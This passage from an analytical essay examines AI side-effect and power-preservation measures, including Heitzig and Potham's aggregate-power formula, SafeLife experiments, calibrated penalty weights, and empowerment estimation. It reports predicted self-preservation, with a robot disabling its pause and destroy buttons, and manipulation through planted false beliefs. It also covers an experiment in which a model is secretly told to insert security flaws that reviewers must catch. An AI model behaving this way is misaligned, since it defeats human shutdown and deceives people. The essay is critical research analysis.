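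Disempowerment focus seems to be enough without either. It requires that a person with unlimited power add nothing, so the curve has to level off as power grows. Anyone who accepts it, even without a view about inequality, therefore accepts that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. A designer who thinks a huge gain to one person could offset any loss to another should reject disempowerment focus.

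### How well does the formula protect a last choice?

A person with 1 bit of power can reliably achieve either of two goals, and a person with 0 bits has no choice left. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, raising k others from 1 bit each can't make up for the loss, however far they rise, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 2, k can be as high as 3. Four people with 1 bit each have terms of 0.25, which add up to 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 1. The other three terms are always above 0, so the sum is greater than 1 and P falls, however much the others gain.

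With four others, the sum starts at 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. After the loss, P rises if the other four terms add up to less than 0.25, an average of 0.0625 each. A term of 0.0625 corresponds to 2 bits, so the gains outweigh the loss if all four others rise above 2 bits. The table shows the level that each of the others has to exceed.

| Number of others, each starting at 1 bit | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
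| 1 | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | Never enough | Never enough |
| 4 | 1.42 bits | 2.00 bits | Never enough |
| 10 | 1.15 bits | 1.26 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 100 | 1.01 bits | 1.02 bits | 1.03 bits |

The formula protects a last choice well when a few people stand to gain a lot, but poorly when many people each stand to gain a little. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes the same problem with adding up harms. If a moderate headache counts as any harm, enough headaches add up to more harm than a premature death.

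A designer could raise ξ for more protection, but protecting one person's last choice against a million others requires a ξ of about 20, which brings P close to maximin and its drawbacks. At that value, raising one person from 1 bit to 1.05 bits would outweigh the losses of 500 others who fall from 3 bits to 1.5.

For people with many options, the aggregate works more like ordinary netting. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets ξ to 1 and gives approximate exchange rates for this case. For example, an agent that takes one of somebody's 20 options has to make up for it by giving at least two to another person with 20, or at least five to a person with 40.

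Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme. They defend it with minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should decide some matters regardless of what others want. The formula matches this idea only loosely. A right to choose one's religion protects that particular choice from any majority, whereas the formula protects a person's last remaining choice, whatever it is, and only until enough other people gain.

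### The ramp in three units

Suppose Ann and Ben can do each of their tasks reliably and without delay. The ramp then has the following effects.

| Measure | Before the ramp | After the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of tasks | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Sum of bits | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2.81 + 1 = 3.81 |
| P with ξ = 1 | −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1 | −log₂ (1/7 + 1/2) = 0.64 |

All three measures let Ann's gains offset Ben's losses, but only a robot that maximises the sum of tasks builds the ramp. Whether a net measure favours an action therefore depends on the unit it uses, so a designer who chooses to count net change must also choose the unit.

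Adding bits amounts to multiplying numbers of tasks. Yang and colleagues added bits when they trained an assistant on the sum of two people's empowerment. Here the product falls from 16 to 14, so the sum of bits falls too, and Ann would need more than eight tasks for it to rise. No number of tasks for Ann would be enough for P, because Ben's term alone is 0.5 after the ramp, as large as the whole sum was before the ramp.

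If the robot left enough of the plank for a bird table, Ben would have three tasks. The terms would then add up to 1/7 + 1/3 = 0.48, and P would rise to 1.07. With this measure, Ann's gain makes up for the loss of one of Ben's tasks but not two.

A limit of zero on each person's overall loss permits the same actions whether loss is measured in tasks or in bits, because anyone who has fewer tasks also has fewer bits. The unit matters again if the designer replaces the limit with a penalty, because the penalty's weight sets how much each lost task or bit counts.

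### Raising the aggregate or keeping it from falling

An agent can try to raise the aggregate, or it can do another job provided that the aggregate doesn't fall. For both purposes, Heitzig and Potham combine the values of P at all later moments, across all possible futures, into a long-term figure called L. L discounts later moments and has two other parameters, one for aversion to uneven power over time and one for aversion to uncertainty.

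The agent that Heitzig and Potham analyse has only one task, which is to raise L. It picks its actions at random but favours those with higher scores, and each extra bit multiplies an action's odds by 2^β. They avoid strict maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which a strict maximiser might drive to harmful extremes. As a result, the agent sometimes takes an action that lowers the aggregate. Suppose the robot must choose between building the original ramp and doing nothing, considering only the next moment and with the two further parameters set to 1. With β = 5, the value used in a small simulation in the 2025 paper, it would still build the ramp about 22 per cent of the time.

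The designer could instead set a floor by requiring that L never decrease, or never fall below its starting level, while the agent does its assigned work. An appendix gives a version in which the agent may take an action only if the expected future is at least as good as one in which P stays at its present level. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the other parameters at 1, the agent could lower P from 1 to 0 for three steps, but not four, if P then rose to 2 permanently.

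A floor leaves the agent free to do its job and gives it no reason to reorganise people's lives to increase their power. But a floor under the aggregate, P, doesn't protect each person. When the bird table is saved, P is above its starting level, but Ben has still lost a task. If the floor is fixed at the start and Ann later raises P by learning new skills, the robot may then take options from Ben until P is back at the floor.

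Heitzig and Potham warn that a floor may also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the landlord will close the workshop at five whatever the robot does. Every action, including standing still, takes the aggregate below its present level, so the robot has no permitted action. The designer could instead set the floor at the level that would result if the robot did nothing, but this brings back the problems of choosing a baseline. An agent that maximises the aggregate always has a best available action, even when every action lowers the aggregate.

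### Taking from one person to give to another

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. In the 2025 paper's simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. Only one person was present, so the simulation couldn't test trade-offs between people. Predictions of how the agent would handle such trade-offs are based on simplified models and informal arguments, and some of the predicted behaviour is unwelcome.

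One objection is that the agent may redistribute power. Suppose each unit of money gives its owner 1 bit of power, and Ann has five units and Ben has one. With ξ = 1, the terms add up to 1/32 + 1/2 = 0.53, so P is 0.91. If they had three units each, the terms would add up to 0.25, and P would rise to 2. An agent that can move money therefore has a reason to take two units from Ann and give them to Ben.

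Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent redistributes power only when this increases aggregate human power, so the effect isn't clearly undesirable. They add that agents designed to maximise welfare can do the same. But they assume that the aggregate is right, which is the point in dispute.

*Quantifying Harm* describes a surgeon who could harvest the organs of a healthy man, Billy, for patients who need them. If the default is that everyone's health stays as it is, harvesting the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a rule that minimises harm protects him.

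P has no default. Suppose two or more patients will die without Billy's organs, and a dead person counts as having 0 bits. Killing Billy then raises P, because fewer people end up with 0 bits. Giving priority to the worst-off doesn't protect him either, because the patients are worse off than he is.

### Useful false beliefs

The agent may also mislead people about each other. Suppose Ann and Ben share a woodpile. Each would take only the wood they need for the day if they expected the other to do the same, but each correctly expects the other to hoard. If the agent tells each of them that the other will take only a day's wood, both can do more than if they knew the truth. Heitzig and Potham expect this kind of manipulation when correct beliefs would make people less able to achieve their goals.

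One suggestion is to penalise the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. This would also give the robot a reason to share its model with people. But as with any penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh it, and it doesn't cover false beliefs about anything other than people's behaviour.

### The button that destroys the robot

Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has x bits of power without the robot's help and y bits with it. Each enabled button adds 1 bit because it gives her another choice. While the robot is paused, she loses the y − x bits that its help adds, and if she destroys it, she loses them permanently. The robot assumes that at every step she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

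For most values of these numbers, the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It also disables the pause button if it expects her to press it often or if its help is very valuable. The robot protects itself because its help counts among her options, and having one more button can't make up for losing that help permanently. The formula gives the robot's survival no value of its own.

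The published calculation probably makes the robot look too tolerant of pauses. In an example where its help raises her power from 90 to 100 bits, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11. But their proof raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their definition of the aggregate raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. With that definition, and with all the aversion parameters at 1, the pause button stays on only if

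γ × p × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

where γ is the robot's discount factor, 0.99 in their example. If the robot's help is worth 3 bits, it accepts a chance of being paused of up to 14 per cent per step. If its help is worth 10 bits, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A very helpful robot would therefore disable the pause button unless people hardly ever used it.

Heitzig and Potham defend this behaviour, as they defend redistribution, by arguing that it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the robot's model of the world include a small chance at every step that the robot stops working or begins to minimise people's power. This is meant to discourage the robot from making people dependent on it and to protect them if it fails.

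Such a robot might also have a reason to keep the destroy button working, since people would need it if the robot turned against them. Heitzig and Potham don't analyse this case. The result would depend on the failure rate the designer chose, and too low a rate would leave the button disabled.

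## Have these penalties been tried outside small simulated worlds?

Researchers have tried a few of these penalties in a large simulated game and with agents built on language models. In these tests, they penalised changes in the agent's own prospects or in scores given by other AI models. Measurements of what bystanders can still do come from much smaller worlds, such as the five-by-five grids used by Yang and colleagues.

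### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game for testing whether agents avoid side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells. Walking past a changing pattern can disrupt it, and the damage may spread. Earlier tests used grids with dozens of possible states, whereas SafeLife has billions. Its designers, Wainwright and Eckersley, thought that penalties on lost reachability or attainable utility needed more research before they would work in worlds this large.

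Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in the game soon afterwards. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and its reward ignored the green patterns that it might destroy on the way. They trained it in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number.
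2. That number became the reward for one extra goal. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
3. The agent learned its real task over 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for any absolute change in the value of the extra goal. The penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

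| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The extra goal came from random exploration, so nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. This supports the idea that damage to one thing people care about usually also affects many unrelated goals. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a second set of runs on the first task, the same default settings removed just under half of the side effects instead of 72 per cent. Turner and colleagues also found that results depended on which levels the program had generated.

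A simpler penalty on the number of changed cells protected green cells better than the attainable utility penalty did in levels where the agent removed red cells and in levels with more green cells to avoid. Those levels hardly changed by themselves, so the agent caused almost every change. The agent earned less reward under the simpler penalty, though, and when new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered about and earned nothing.

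Two results raise concerns about using the method elsewhere. When the final penalty weight exceeded 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Adding more extra goals also made it perform worse, although in the small grids more goals had reduced side effects. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, so a designer can't assume that more goals give better protection.

The experiment penalised absolute change in the agent's own prospects, and no other agent was present. We therefore can't learn from it whether penalising total loss or net change would protect other people better.

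### Setting the penalty weight automatically

The frozen SafeLife agent illustrates how hard it is to choose a penalty weight in advance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adjust the weight while the agent works. They also replace value functions with any scores that reviewers can give to an action. The penalty is

penalty(action) = sum over reviewers of |score of the action − score of a safe default|

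The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, α. After each decision, the method updates the weight:

new weight = old weight + η × (violation − α)

where "violation" is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 10 per cent and η = 0.3, the weight rises by 0.27 after a violation and falls by 0.03 after a harmless action. It stays level only if there are nine harmless actions for every violation, which is the rate the designer asked for.

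Overman and Bayati prove an upper bound on the violation rate over the first n decisions:

violation rate ≤ α + ((W − starting weight) / η + 1) / n

W is a weight so high that the agent always chooses the safe default. If W is 3 and the starting weight is 0, the bound after 300 decisions is 3.7 percentage points above the target. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that somebody finds out after each action whether it did harm.

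In the main test, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. In half of the cases, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model then scored each patch, with the least thorough one as the default. The last column, calculated separately, gives the share of problems that would be solved by choosing at random between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set to let through the same share of flawed patches.

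| Target violation rate | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates are close to the targets, but the method solved only one to four more problems out of 300 than the coin would have. The reviewers' scores therefore did little to separate flawed patches from sound ones, and most of the safety came from using the thorough patch less often. The method does find the right mixture without knowing how common the flaws are. When the researchers raised the chance of a flaw from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the violation rate stayed near its target.

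Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, violations in one game fell from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 per cent and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so the accuracy of these rates depends on its judgement.

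In a grid world where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, an agent with an adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for one with a fixed weight. Their violation rates were nearly the same.

Reviewers could in principle score what each affected person can still do, although nobody did so in these tests. The choice between total loss and net change would then affect the guarantee. A version of the proof needs only that every harmful action has a penalty above some minimum. Total loss meets this condition if every harmful action noticeably lowers at least one score. Net change may not, because an action that lowers Ben's score and raises Ann's by the same amount has a penalty of zero, so giving the penalty more weight won't deter it. If Ann gains more than Ben loses, a higher weight makes the harmful action more attractive.

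The guarantee covers an average, so an irreversible mistake counts the same as a small one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much an agent's actions influence what happens later, using only written records of what it saw and did. Their program converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to descriptions of the same situation. It then learns to recognise which later situation followed from which earlier one, with and without the agent's action as input. Including the action helps more when the action had more influence, so the average improvement, in bits, is an estimate of effective empowerment.

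In two small games, Song and colleagues could check their empowerment estimates against direct counts, and the rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94. They then applied the method to agents that browse websites or handle customer service. In three of four kinds of website, agents with higher empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. The method also detected agents gaining access to a restricted system. In a test where an agent had to find a password and log in, entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure shows roughly how large the estimation error is.

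The method is unreliable in other ways. One model left the test websites for the real internet in 40 per cent of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help with the task. In a customer-service test, weak models used made-up commands and got many different error messages, which the method counted as influence. Simply asking a language model to estimate empowerment gave worse results, 10 to 25 times too high.

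Could the same method measure the people whom an AI affects? The calculation needs no goals, so in principle a company could feed it records of what Mara saw and did. Song and colleagues tested only AI agents, however, and using it on people would raise several difficulties:

- It needs many records. Even the small games took 800 recorded attempts, and a comparison would need records both with and without the AI.
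- Collecting the records would mean watching people closely. Song and colleagues themselves warn about privacy.
- It measures the influence people actually use. If Ann has never tried to enter the pottery room, her records won't show that a robot has locked it.
- It works from past records, whereas a penalty has to predict a loss before the AI acts.

For now, the method seems better suited to noticing when an AI is gaining control than to penalising it for reducing somebody else's.

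### No direct comparison of total loss and net change

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare total loss with net change for language-model agents. The closest is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), in which agents do favours for one another that may harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced harm among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by the same 7 percentage points.

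This penalty resembles total loss more than net change, because it targets harm to the absent team. But it penalises harmful favours rather than lost options, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when other agents' gains reduce the penalty. The researchers also tried automatic reports of errors that earlier changes had caused, which seemed to help agents keep granting favours but in safer ways.

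Other recent work makes the actions of language-model agents easier to undo. *POLAR* (2026) explains how the system that rejects hard-to-reverse commands scores them using the relations between the kinds of things each command affects. People can therefore inspect the score and possible side effects before a command runs. The paper also describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. Such tools can repair a database, but they don't measure what other people couldn't do in the meantime.

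### Why other people's options are hard to estimate

Impact measures remain limited to simple worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) attributes this partly to the difficulty of modelling what others can do, since advanced agents work in places that nobody can fully observe. To penalise a robot for reducing Mara's options, for example, a designer needs a model that includes her keys, her skills and how other people will respond to her, much of which the robot can't see.

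The model must also predict what Mara could have done if the robot had not acted. In a chaotic world, this comparison makes ordinary movements look like large impacts. Lindner and colleagues add that better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the effects. The problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable effects, because the agent can avoid those actions and still do its work.

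The designer then needs a list of goals or states. In SafeLife, one automatically generated goal was enough, but the green patterns followed the same small set of rules as everything else. There is no reason to expect one arbitrary goal to capture both Ann's need for a ramp and Ben's need for a plank.

Estimating each person's ability also takes time and computing power. In SafeLife, training took 8 hours on a graphics processor with one extra goal and 6 hours without it. If 50 people each had 20 goals and every goal added 2 hours, the extra training would take 2,000 hours. A single network that handles many goals could greatly reduce the training time, but it would still need new data whenever people or their surroundings changed.

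Even good estimates of loss contain errors, and an agent that searches for the best score will tend to pick plans whose loss is underestimated. Suppose every available plan earns the same reward and has a true loss of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated loss, which averages 0.54 with 10 plans, 0.25 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. Searching more plans therefore makes the chosen plan look almost harmless, although its true loss is still 1.

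Scoring errors also weaken Overman and Bayati's guarantee. Suppose a harmful action is worth at most 1 more to the agent than the default, and accurate scores would give it a penalty of at least 0.5. A weight of 2 is then enough to prevent the action. If the reviewers' errors can total 0.1, the penalty may fall to 0.3, and the weight needed rises to 3.3. If they can total 0.25, the penalty may disappear, and the proof no longer provides a safe weight.

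The same estimation errors can distort total loss much more than net change. Suppose an action has no effect on 1,000 options, but the estimated change in each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a net sum, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 3 options in either direction. Total loss includes only the errors that look like losses, which add up to about 40 options. Doing nothing has a loss of exactly zero because it is the baseline, so a penalty on total loss can stop the agent from doing harmless work.

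With net change, the agent can instead exploit estimation errors that happen to favour it. Among 100 actions that help nobody, it will typically find one that seems to add about 8 options. A designer using total loss could ignore estimated losses below 0.3, which would remove nearly all the false losses. But if an agent then took 0.1 from each of the 1,000 options, few of the estimated losses would exceed 0.3, so it would be penalised for a loss of only about 8 when the true loss was 100.
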